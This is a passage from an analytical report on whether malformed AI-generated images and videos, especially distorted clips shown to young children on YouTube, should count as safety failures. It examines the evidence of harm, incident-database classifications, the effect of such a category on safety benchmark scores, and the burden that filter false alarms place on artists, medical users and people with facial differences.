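**Acute fear and disturbed sleep.** There is direct evidence that screen content can cause immediate fear in children. Cantor's team often checked what children said against their facial expressions, bodily responses and behaviour. The evidence on sleep is weaker. In a 1999 survey of almost 500 parents in Rhode Island, nearly 10 percent said television gave their child nightmares as often as once a week, but parents can't observe what caused a nightmare. Malformed AI output could plausibly have both effects, though we can only infer this from ordinary television.

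**Lasting avoidance or anxiety.** In 1991, Cantor and Becky Omdahl showed dramatized accidents to children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Those who saw a drowning were less willing to go canoeing than other children, and those who saw a deadly house fire were less keen to build a fire in a fireplace. This is good evidence that fiction can cause short-term avoidance. The recall surveys are evidence that avoidance can last, but they don't establish what caused it. Psychiatrists have also described patients who had disabling anxiety for days or weeks after seeing films such as *The Exorcist*, usually while under other stresses.

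The evidence for lasting injury from malformed output is even weaker. Drownings and fires are real dangers, so a child who avoids canoes has learned something, even if the child is now too cautious. It isn't clear what a child would avoid after seeing a dancer with her head on backwards, though the most obvious candidates are the character, the app or going to bed alone.

Faulty videos might also give children false beliefs about bodies, animals and objects. *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a clip in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese news report *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, fears that preschoolers will absorb such errors because they are still learning how balls roll and where animals come from. Teachers and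 education researchers express similar fears in *AI Videos Are Warping Early Learning, Teachers Say* (Stone, 2026), but nobody quoted there has measured what children learned.

The fear has some basis. PBS News (*Helpful or harmful?*, 2026) reports that Lauren Girouard, who researches children and technology, thinks preschoolers can learn information from it, so they can presumably learn mistakes too. But Langer and colleagues cite earlier work in which children were generally sceptical of implausible claims, and preschoolers considered a computer's past accuracy when deciding whether to trust it. Children have also watched talking animals for generations. Researchers could test the fear by showing preschoolers the hatching horse and asking them a week later where foals come from.

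Even if the worry that these videos mislead children proves justified, it would be a poor reason to have a category for disturbing content. A child could be misled by the hatching horse and still find it delightful, and a melting face could terrify a child without teaching anything false. Misleading children is a problem of accuracy, and it would matter most in videos that claim to be educational.

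A meta-analysis described by PsyPost found that children did moderately worse on tests of attention and self-control immediately after watching programmes with impossible events than after watching realistic ones. Many well-made cartoons are as full of impossible events as malformed videos are, so counting this short-term effect as a safety failure would mean counting much of children's television as one too.

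### What protects children, and why autoplay removes it

Having someone else there can help a frightened child. Cantor reports an experiment in which older siblings often comforted younger ones during a scary film without being asked, and sometimes succeeded. But parents tend to underestimate how often their children are frightened and how much scary material the children see.

Adults usually explain to a frightened child that the monster isn't real. In one experiment, older elementary school children who were told to remember this during *The Wizard of Oz* were less afraid than classmates who received no instructions, but the reminder didn't help preschoolers. Telling young children that a realistic danger is unlikely can even frighten them more. A blanket, a snack or gradual exposure helps young children more. For example, children who had first seen a rubber tarantula were less upset by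 a film scene with real tarantulas. Young children respond better to explanations that are simple, repeated and accompanied by a demonstration.

Knowing that a program drew a face badly may reassure an adult, but it probably won't help a three-year-old. Older children could use the explanation but may not think of it themselves. Langer and colleagues showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a mixture of human and AI-generated material and told them that half came from a "SmartBot". The children identified the source correctly 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, while adults were right 59 percent of the time. For faces, the children were right only 43 percent of the time, mostly because they mistook AI-generated faces for real ones. The pictures weren't chosen for obvious faults, so children might do better with a melting face. Some did mention blurred backgrounds or stretched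 photographs.

Being able to stop watching is the simplest protection. In *Dealing with fear and media*, MediaSmarts, a Canadian media education organization, advises parents to promise that they will turn a programme off if it gets too scary, and to repeat the offer when something frightening happens. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that stopping prevents lasting fear.

A toddler alone with a tablet on autoplay may have none of these protections. Nobody is there to comfort her, an explanation wouldn't help much, and she may not know how to stop the video. The clips can be ten seconds long, and Zhang notes that a child can watch dozens in a row without a parent noticing. Choosing a good first video doesn't solve the problem, because the service picks the next one. A teacher using autoplay can step in, but Allison Bacon, a school technology coordinator quoted by Stone, still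 advises teachers never to rely on it.

The Canadian Paediatric Society, in *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, advises against any AI-generated video for children under five, mainly because young children need human interaction and such videos are often nonsense. The advice therefore doesn't depend on whether malformed faces frighten children. A children's service that wants to keep such videos could at least turn autoplay off by default and have an adult check each clip for grotesque faces and sudden transformations before a child sees it.

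## Field reports and incident records of distorted AI videos for children

Without experiments on young children, the closest evidence comes from journalists who have looked at how much AI video YouTube offers young children. The New York Times published the most detailed investigation in February 2026. Its reporters reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, and they found the horse with two arms and four legs.

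The longer version of the article, Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, explains how they drew the sample. Over several weeks, they opened a private browser at different times of day and watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel. They then scrolled through the recommended Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) for 15 minutes at a time. To decide whether a video was AI-generated, they looked for YouTube's label and for visual errors, and used an AI detector.

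This is a sensible way to find out what YouTube offers a new viewer, though a child with a viewing history might see something different. The article doesn't estimate how many AI videos are distorted, and this method would be a poor way to do so because the reporters used distortion as one of their clues that a video was AI-generated.

The 40 percent figure that people quote from the review comes from one 15-minute session. After CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40 percent of the videos in that session appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. If the videos averaged 30 seconds, the session covered about 30, so the figure may rest on about a dozen clips. The article gives no percentage for the whole sample. Campaigners have since treated the figure as a general rate. At a July webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that 40 percent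 of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content.

Other counts also suggest there is a lot of this material. The video-editing company Kapwing reported in November 2025 that about 21 percent of the Shorts YouTube showed a new user were "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content, though that user wasn't a child. Kapwing also checked 100 TikTok videos with the hashtag #cartoonkids and judged only three to be human-made, according to Futurism. Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* that the YouTube channel Jo Jo Funland posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, while *Sesame Street* has posted about 3,900 in 20 years.

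Young children are therefore very likely to come across AI-generated video. It is still unknown how much of it is malformed, because all of these figures include AI videos with no visible faults.

### Distortions, mistakes and dangerous acts

The Times and Sullivan found several kinds of fault, and only distortion is an artifact in itself.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Is it an artifact? |
|---|---|---|
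| Distortion | A horse with arms; people and animals with warped faces or extra body parts | Yes, unless the creator asked for it |
| Factual error | "Red means stop, and green means right"; a lesson on vowels that shows consonants | Not in itself |
| Dangerous act | A baby swallowing whole grapes; children walking in the road in front of moving cars | Not in itself |

Garbled writing can be both an artifact and a factual error. For example, the subtitles of a song about the 50 US states included "Conmecticut" and "Ribio Island".

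The dangerous acts are the videos' most serious fault and have the least to do with distortion. Whole grapes can choke a baby, and honey, which a baby eats in another video, can cause infant botulism, which can be fatal. A perfectly drawn video of either would be just as dangerous if a parent or child copied it, so a safety team could object to these videos without taking a position on warped faces.

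Some videos have all three faults. "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", the video with the mistaken traffic rule, also shows children riding without seatbelts and a girl floating alongside a moving car. The children's hair and clothes change from scene to scene. If someone recorded this only as a harmful AI video, readers couldn't tell whether the harm came from the floating girl or the missing seatbelts.

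The horse's arms may not be an artifact. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's use of YouTube, discussed the clip at the Brookings webinar. She said the egg is a familiar way to hold children's attention, because they want to see what comes out. She grouped the arms with other bizarre images that make people look, such as a pregnant vulture. The creator may have asked for a horse with arms, or the generator may have added them by mistake and the creator left them in, either without noticing or because odd videos get clicks. The Times doesn't give the prompt, which would show whether the creator asked for the arms.

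The Times review contains very little about how children reacted. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, found several Shorts she considered disturbing in her two-year-old's viewing history and removed the app from the family's iPad. The article doesn't mention whether her daughter was upset. The specialists it quotes worry mainly about overloaded attention and confusion between fantasy and reality, and hardly at all about fear.

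Radesky told the webinar that low-quality media puts children at higher risk of behavioural and sleep problems. The research on this concerns low-quality media in general, so it can't show whether a video with distorted images, such as a horse with arms, is any worse for sleep than a dull cartoon without them.

### Elsagate and deliberately disturbing videos

YouTube had a scandal over disturbing children's videos, known as Elsagate, long before AI generators could make such videos. In 2017, journalists and parents found thousands of videos that showed familiar characters, such as Elsa from *Frozen* and Peppa Pig, in scenes of graphic violence, sex and drug use. The uploaders added tags such as "education" and "fun", which helped the videos get past filters, including those of YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children. In an interview for *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino,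 2026), Franz recalls that YouTube eventually removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels.

Elsagate shows that disturbing videos can reach children on a large scale through a service that parents trust. It is a weaker precedent for treating artifacts as safety failures, because the videos' makers chose to include violence. Better animation would not have made the videos more suitable for children, and might have made them worse. An accidental extra arm, by contrast, disappears when the generator improves or when someone checks the clip before posting it.

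A distorted video can frighten a three-year-old whether or not its creator meant it to. Intent matters more for deciding what to do. YouTube could deal with Elsagate by finding and banning the people responsible, but a ban does little about a generator that keeps adding arms to horses in other users' videos.

AI has also made deliberately disturbing videos cheaper to produce. In a recent TikTok genre, cartoon fruit and vegetables torture and dismember one another. These videos are closer to Elsagate than to the Times's horse, and their creators requested the horror, even though the children who come across them didn't.

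### The letter to YouTube

On April 1, 2026, Fairplay sent an open letter about AI slop to the heads of YouTube and its parent company, Google. Fairplay's press release, *YouTube* (2026), lists 135 organizations and 102 individual experts as signatories, though some coverage credited the letter to more than 200 organizations.

They asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content, ban it from YouTube Kids, and ban AI-generated children's videos from the main site. They also wanted YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18, give parents a switch to turn it off, and stop investing in AI videos for children. Google had recently put $1 million into Animaj, a studio that makes them.

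Malformed bodies play a small part in this campaign. The signatories' main complaints are that AI slop distorts children's sense of reality, interferes with learning and captures their attention. One signatory, the University of Chicago surgeon Dana Suskind, mentioned "disturbing images" in a statement for the press release, but she concluded that the videos were "toddler misinformation". The proposed bans would remove all AI videos, whether malformed or good, but would leave up disturbing cartoons drawn by hand.

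The letter also cites the lack of evidence that AI slop is safe for children. It is reasonable to expect the company to show that a product aimed at toddlers is safe. But this argument is about the burden of proof, and it would apply equally to any new kind of children's video. It provides no evidence that the videos have hurt anyone.

YouTube spokesman Boot Bullwinkle replied that YouTube Kids limited AI-generated content to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents could block channels, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026). He said the company was also developing labels for the app. His description is hard to reconcile with the Times review from two months earlier, which found such videos easy to come across on YouTube Kids.

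### What YouTube removes and what it merely stops paying for

YouTube had already acted on some of the videos that journalists sent it. After The Times sent it five channels as examples, YouTube stopped all five from earning advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids, but left them on the main site. It also removed three very realistic AI videos from YouTube Kids, and took down another video, in which animals were chased and changed colour after an injection, for violating its child safety policies.

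After Sullivan's article, YouTube terminated six channels for breaking its terms of service and a seventh for breaking its spam policy. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in January 2026, though these weren't specifically children's channels. YouTube didn't publicly give malformed bodies as the reason in any of these cases.

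Franz complains that the company mostly acts on channels that get press coverage. The record so far supports her, at least for children's videos. The number of removals therefore reflects what journalists have looked for and can't be used to estimate how many harmful videos there are.

YouTube's current rules still allow AI-generated videos, as McClure (2026) notes in *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy*. Several of the rules could affect a malformed video for children:

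- **Labels.** Since May 2026, realistic AI videos have carried a prominent label, which YouTube can add automatically. For animated ones, any disclosure is in the expanded description, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). A label alone doesn't affect whether YouTube recommends a video or pays its creator.
- **Payment.** Guidance from July 2026 denies revenue to "unsatisfying or off-putting" content. One example is a video that joins "unrelated or inconsistent AI clips to surprise or shock viewers", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content* (2026).
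- **Distress and gore.** Since March 2026, creators have earned no advertising revenue from videos that show young-looking characters in distress together with shocking material such as body parts. YouTube applies this to non-human characters too.
- **YouTube Kids.** Since July 2022, the company's policy has been to remove low-quality children's videos from the app if they use deception, sensationalism or manipulation to attract clicks.

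The labelling rule is of little use against malformed cartoons. The new labels didn't apply to YouTube Kids when they were introduced, according to projuktizonebd's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026), a copy of a Mashable report. Franz objected in Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026) that the disclosures for animated videos, which make up most of children's feeds, would be buried in descriptions. Many of the children can't read, so a label could at most help a parent choose videos.

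The payment rule comes closer to covering artifacts, but its example concerns clips put together to shock viewers, so a creator whose video accidentally shows a six-legged dog might not break it. The only penalty is lost income. YouTube mostly treats clumsy AI video as a quality problem, with a stricter standard for its children's app. This is fairly close to the third answer, which would count malformed outputs as safety failures only for certain audiences, but the stricter standard targets manipulation and low quality rather than grotesque content.

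### The study behind the August 2026 headlines

In August 2026, news stories seemed to provide the missing evidence of harm. Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) attributed the finding in its headline to a new study. Nextory's *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026), which reproduces the article's opening paragraphs, identifies the source as an analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research on how extremists use the internet.

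The analysis, *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), is a short essay by three researchers at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism, and it doesn't support the headline. The researchers monitored TikTok for AI videos about violent fruit and vegetables. They describe a carrot killing a potato with a saw, and a "Carrot Khalifah" who promises that the Carrot State will rise again, in imitation of an Islamic State slogan. Some accounts and comments refer to neo-Nazi groups. The researchers worry that such videos make violence seem funny or normal, and that young viewers might go on to real extremist material.

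The authors tested no children. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'* points out that the essay contains no cognitive tests, control group or stated age range. The authors use "brain rot" in its popular sense, the effect of too much frantic and meaningless media, and don't claim to have diagnosed anything. When they discuss harm, they mostly say only that it may happen.

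The essay is useful evidence that people are making gory cartoons that look innocent and spreading them on TikTok. It doesn't establish that the cartoons cause violence or cognitive decline. It also isn't evidence about unintended artifacts, because whoever made the carrot video intended the carrot to kill the potato.

### How the OECD monitor files these stories

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and sorts them into incidents and hazards. In 2024, it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as damage to someone's health, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

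Four entries from November 2025 to March 2026 are about young children and AI-generated content. A fifth, from August 2026, is about the violent vegetables. The table compares the reasons for each classification with the evidence of harm.

| Subject of the entry | Classification | Reason given | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing AI videos in China (November 2025) | Incident | Harm is "indirect but plausible and significant" | Psychologists' warnings, and children repeating strange phrases |
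| AI videos for children under two on YouTube Kids | Incident | "the harm is occurring" | Warnings that the videos may slow brain development |
| YouTube's recommendations to children (February 2026) | Incident | Harm is "realized, not just potential" | Examples of videos and expert opinion |
| Young children's exposure to AI generally | Hazard | "no concrete harm is reported" | Expert warnings |
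| Violent fruit and vegetables (August 2026) | Incident | "realized harm rather than just a potential risk" | The researchers' concerns about what the videos may do |

The February entry, OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithms Flood Children's Feeds with Harmful AI-Generated Videos*, seems to be based on the Times review. It is the only one of the five whose summary mentions "distorted visuals". It lists cognitive overload, misinformation and disrupted development as harms that have already happened because children are watching the videos. But the Times did not measure any of these harms. It showed that YouTube recommended the videos, which establishes exposure at most.

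The entry on under-twos, OECD's *AI-Generated Videos on YouTube Kids Raise Alarms Over Child Development Harm*, also treats a possible harm as an actual one. It reports experts' warnings that the videos "may cause" slower brain development, then classifies the story as an incident on the grounds that the harm is occurring. The hazard entry, OECD's *Potential Developmental Risks of AI Exposure for Young Children*, describes very similar warnings but correctly notes that nobody has reported an actual injury. On this evidence, both entries should be classified as hazards.

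The Chinese entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Disturbing Videos Harm Children's Mental Health in China*, offers somewhat more evidence. It links to several news articles, and the summary of one describes children picking up meaningless phrases from the videos. That is an observed effect, though children also repeat nonsense from songs and playground games. The videos, some of them AI-altered versions of traditional stories, were violent as well as strange, so any distress might have come from the violence. Even the entry's main explanation is inconsistent, describing the harm sometimes as plausible and sometimes as real.

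The August entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), describes the radicalization researchers feared as harm that has already occurred, but it identifies no child who became radicalized.

One likely reason for these inconsistencies is that a program writes the summaries and explanations. The monitor labels them "AI generated" and includes a warning not to report them as the official views of the OECD or its members, so it would be wrong to cite an entry as an OECD finding that distorted videos have injured children. The entries are still a convenient index of news stories, as long as the reader checks the stories.

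### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection with entries reviewed by human editors, uses a more candid definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and an "issue" as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Because the harm only has to be alleged, editors can include a case without deciding whether the allegation is true.

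The first entry in the database concerns YouTube Kids, which showed children inappropriate videos in 2015. People had made the videos, so the AI systems at fault were those that filtered and recommended them. The case is a useful precedent for blaming the service that delivers a disturbing clip as well as the generator that produced it.

By these criteria, a general warning that malformed videos might upset toddlers would qualify as an issue. If a parent reported that one such video had kept a child awake for a week, the editors could treat it as an incident, even though they couldn't be sure the video was the cause. Adding up incidents in either database would therefore give a count of reports and allegations, many of which might involve no injury.

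The reports and entries described here leave little doubt that children encounter strange AI videos in large numbers and that parents and pediatricians are worried. But none documents a child who was psychologically injured because a generated body or face was malformed. Such cases may exist, since parents rarely report nightmares to newspapers and no service seems to ask parents about them.

A children's video service could collect much better evidence with a short form asking parents for the clip, the child's age, what frightened the child, and whether anyone was watching with them. A second message two weeks later would ask whether the child was still avoiding the app or sleeping badly. The service could then compare reports about malformed clips with reports about ordinary clips with similar view counts. Parents would still be guessing at the cause, but their answers would at least distinguish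 a child who cried for a minute from one who was still afraid to sleep alone two weeks later.

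## What a disturbing-content category does to safety scores and filters

Developers compare each new model with the previous one partly by violation rate. On ordinary requests, malformed outputs are probably much more common than abusive ones, so a rate that counts both equally would mostly reflect how well the model draws.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests an old model and its successor on the same 10,000 prompts. The numbers here are invented, and each faulty output belongs to only one group. A severe harm might be a realistic sexual image of a real person, and a moderate one an insulting ethnic stereotype.

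| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate harms | 80 | 80 |
| Malformed outputs | 900 | 100 |
| Violation rate with malformed outputs | 1,000 / 10,000 = 10% | 220 / 10,000 = 2.2% |
| Violation rate without them | 100 / 10,000 = 1.0% | 120 / 10,000 = 1.2% |

The developer could truthfully announce that violations had fallen by 78 percent, although severe harms had doubled. Leaving out malformed outputs turns the fall into a rise, from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The change still looks small because the total includes moderate harms, which stayed the same.

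The category also affects which repairs look worthwhile. Eliminating all 20 severe harms from the old model would reduce its failure rate only from 10 to 9.8 percent. An engineer could achieve the same reduction by fixing 20 of the 900 malformed outputs.

Severity weighting, which scores failures by how bad they are, is the obvious response. The tester multiplies the number of failures in each group by a weight and adds up the results:

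| Weights (severe / moderate / malformed) | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 1,000 | 220 | 78% lower |
| 10 / 3 / 1 | 1,340 | 740 | 45% lower |
| 40 / 10 / 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | None |
| 100 / 10 / 1 | 3,700 | 4,900 | 32% higher |
| 1,000 / 10 / 1 | 21,700 | 40,900 | 88% higher |

The weight for moderate harms can't affect which model does better, because both models have 80 of them. The new model has 20 more severe harms and 800 fewer malformed outputs, so it scores worse only if

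20 × severe weight > 800 × malformed weight,

which means that one severe harm has to count for more than 40 malformed outputs.

If the severe harms are sexual images of real people and the malformed outputs are fused hands, most people would readily accept that ratio, which makes the new model worse. The answer is less obvious if the malformed outputs are melting faces in an app for toddlers. Weighting still involves a value judgment, but the tester has to write it down. The tester should do so before seeing the results, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can choose them to favor either model.

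### The same calculation with published data

Qu and colleagues published enough detail from their 2023 test of four image generators to calculate a range for the unsafe share without the "disturbing" category. An exact figure isn't possible because an image could have several labels, and some disturbing images would still count as unsafe because they were also violent or sexual. The low end of the range assumes that no disturbing image had another label. The high end assumes that no image had more than one of the remaining labels.

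| Model | Unsafe share | Without "disturbing" |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 18.9% | 13.3–15.2% |
| DALL-E mini | 16.6% | 8.6–9.4% |
| Latent Diffusion | 15.5% | 10.7–11.1% |
| Unofficial DALL-E 2 replica | 7.2% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Average | 14.6% | 9.1–9.9% |

DALL-E mini looks less safe than Latent Diffusion if the disturbing category is counted and safer if it isn't, however much the labels overlap. Anyone choosing between the two models would need to know whether the total included disturbing images.

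The difference between these two models more likely comes from how they responded to requests for horror than from artifacts such as the smeared faces DALL-E mini was notorious for in 2022. When the prompts were ordinary captions, the classifier flagged 0.73 percent of the images from each model.

A classifier produced all of those figures. Qu and colleagues also labelled 800 images by hand and found 220 of them unsafe, or 27.5 percent. Those 220 images had 246 labels in total, 68 of which were "disturbing". Without that category, the unsafe share would be between 19.0 and 22.3 percent.

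The calculation is much less informative for the videos that Pang and colleagues collected, because many of them have more than one label. Removing the "Distorted/Weird" category would leave the unsafe share somewhere between 27.4 and 44.4 percent. The share would stay at 44.4 percent if every "Distorted/Weird" video also had another label, and it can't fall below 27.4 percent because 579 of the 2,112 videos were labeled "Terrifying".

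Researchers could solve this by publishing one more number, the share of outputs for which the disputed category was the only label:

share without the category = share with it − share in that category alone

Some benchmarks are much less sensitive to the choice. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their 14 subcategories its own prompts and averaged the 14 results. Dropping the two disturbing subcategories changes Stable Diffusion 1.4's score only from 79.0 to 78.5 percent and that of HiDream, a much newer model, from 90.3 to 91.0. PixArt's score changes most, from 77.4 to 74.7. Only two nearly tied models swap ranks. However, the plain average that keeps the scores stable also gives a trademarked logo the same weight as explicit pornography.

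### Better pictures and safer models

A violation rate that includes artifacts partly measures capability, so the safetywashing that Fearnley and Habli describe could happen without anyone intending to mislead.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on existing safety benchmarks track general capability. They studied language models and image classifiers, but not image generators. For chat models, they combined the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

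MT-Bench, a conversation test that people use to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore improve its MT-Bench score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, since they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of it.

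Zhang and colleagues rank their eight image generators by capability, which allows a similar calculation for requested content. Across all 14 subcategories, the rank correlation between capability and risk is 0.81, so better generators were mostly riskier. For the two disturbing subcategories, it is only 0.36. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the relationship is probably the opposite of the one for artifacts, where better generators do less harm, if any.

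A category that combined requested horror with accidental artifacts would be particularly hard to interpret. A new model could become better at drawing gore on request and less likely to distort faces, yet its score might not change.

Both effects can occur in the same video. Two of the three generators that Pang and colleagues tested sometimes responded to pornographic prompts with chaotic, low-quality clips instead of pornography. Such a clip would improve a model's score on sexual content but could worsen its score on distorted content. These two generators produced slightly fewer distorted videos than the third, however, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale.

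A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be relevant to safety. Brakes that fail less often make drivers safer, even if the engineers were only trying to build a better car. Similarly, if malformed clips frighten toddlers, a generator that produces fewer of them is better for toddlers. But that improvement wouldn't show that the developer had made progress on preventing abuse, or that its safety work had caused the change.

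Conflicting results for Stable Diffusion 3 raise broader doubts about what these benchmarks measure. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest model tested, although about 55 percent of its images were unsafe. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it was the riskiest of eight. The two benchmarks used different prompts and compared different models, but the way Zhang and colleagues selected prompts may also have contributed to the conflict. They chose which prompts to keep by testing them on Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, FLUX. Scoring Stable Diffusion 3 on the remaining prompts probably exaggerates its risk, which weakens the evidence that capable generators are more dangerous.

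Language-model benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In a 2025 review, *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 of them and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. For images, Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators can't separate safety from quality. If so, leaving the distortion category out of a benchmark won't completely remove distortion from the score.

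### How labellers' standards may change

As generators improve, labellers will see fewer malformed outputs, which might change what they consider malformed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this kind of change in seven experiments, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018).

In the simplest experiment, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When the share stayed at half, students didn't change their standard.

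Warning students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. Asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent didn't prevent it either. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

In another of the experiments, which is closer to labelling disturbing images, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, seeing each for half a second. As threatening faces became rare, the students began judging more neutral faces as threatening. The effect also appeared when 84 students reviewed research proposals and the share that were unethical fell from a third to about 4 percent.

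Later work shows that the effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people again widened the category as blue dots became rare, but they narrowed it when they learned after each answer whether it was right. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the round with feedback didn't widen the category afterwards. The narrowing matches older studies of simulated baggage screening, in which people missed more weapons when weapons were rare.

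Albrecht and Spektor review other limits in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. One follow-up study found that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. Others found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

Labellers who judge how disturbing a picture is usually get no feedback, because there is no agreed right answer. The experiments therefore predict that they will become stricter as bad cases grow rare, and start flagging slightly odd thumbs as well as melted faces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that malformed outputs fall from 900 to 100 in 10,000 between one model and the next, while each model also produces 1,000 borderline ones. If labellers flag 5 percent of the borderline outputs at first and 25 percent later, the count goes from 900 + 50 = 950 to 100 + 250 = 350. That is a fall of 63 percent,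 which understates the 89 percent fall in malformed outputs.

This bias works against safetywashing because it hides some of the improvement, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out. It probably affects moderators who judge hundreds of pictures a day more than volunteers who see 30 or 50. A simple precaution is to shuffle outputs from the old and new models into the same batch without telling labellers which is which. Any shift in their standard would then affect both models equally.

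Automated judges may behave differently. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. It favoured the common category and correctly identified only 61 percent of the rare items. However, the network had received feedback in the form of correct answers, and it was far simpler than the models that now grade pictures. A fixed model that grades each picture separately shouldn't change its standard during a test, but the standard could change when the developer retrains or replaces the model.

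### What a filter blocks by mistake

A developer that counts disturbing outputs as unsafe will probably want to block them. Most existing filters were built to catch other things, and they make many mistakes. Qu and colleagues labelled a set of images by hand and found that about half of those flagged by the Q16 classifier were safe, as were about 41 percent of those flagged by Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. Schramowski and colleagues avoided the built-in filter in their study because it raised so many false alarms.

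Shocking images are among the easier unsafe images for filters to detect. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight filters using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images a filter catches with how often its warnings are right. A perfect filter scores 1. The average was close to 0.8 for shocking and sexual images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Adding many shocking images to a test could therefore raise a filter's overall score even if it became no better at detecting hate. But people had deliberately made or searched for most of the images in this test, and accidental artifacts may be much harder to detect.

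Even an accurate filter will block many good pictures if bad ones are rare. Pang and colleagues built a filter that inspects a video while the generator is still removing noise, so that it can stop an unsafe clip early. For one generator, AnimateDiff, a balanced setting caught 95 percent of unsafe videos and passed 88 percent of harmless ones. If a filter did equally well on a million videos of people, 27,000 of them badly distorted, it would block

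- 0.95 × 27,000 = 25,650 distorted videos, and
- 0.12 × 973,000 = 116,760 normal ones.

About 82 percent of the blocked videos would have nothing wrong with them. A setting that was more cautious about blocking let through nearly all harmless videos but missed about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

For an ordinary request, a false alarm may delay the user by only a few seconds, because the service can generate another clip. Generating again doesn't help when the filter wrongly flags what the user wants as a malformation. False alarms therefore mainly burden people who make horror art, need medical pictures, or want to depict a body that looks unusual.

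A filter for disturbing content would refuse a horror artist's request for a melting zombie every time, even though the artist wanted exactly that picture. Medical pictures pose a similar problem, since wounds, tumours and skin diseases also distort bodies. Instagram's automated nudity filter made a similar error in 2020, when it removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. The company's rules allowed such pictures for raising awareness, and Facebook, which owned Instagram, later conceded that the removal was a mistake.

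A disturbing-content category would do the most serious harm to people with facial differences or disabilities. TikTok shows what can happen when moderators act on how people look. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported on leaked rules under which TikTok moderators limited the reach of people they considered vulnerable to bullying, including people with facial disfigurement, Down syndrome or autism. TikTok said the policy had been a temporary attempt to reduce bullying and admitted that it was wrong.

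In March 2020 The Intercept published other internal TikTok rules, which directed moderators to keep people with "ugly facial looks" or an "abnormal body shape" out of the app's main feed. The stated reason was that videos of them would appeal less to new users. TikTok said most of the rules were no longer in use or had never been in force, and again described them as an attempt to prevent bullying.

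The TikTok case shows that a company can exclude disabled people while believing, or at least saying, that it is protecting someone. It doesn't show how often an AI filter would make this mistake, because TikTok's moderators were people applying written rules to real videos. Diel and MacDorman's eeriness ratings suggest that a filter trained on human ratings could exclude disabled people without any written rule.

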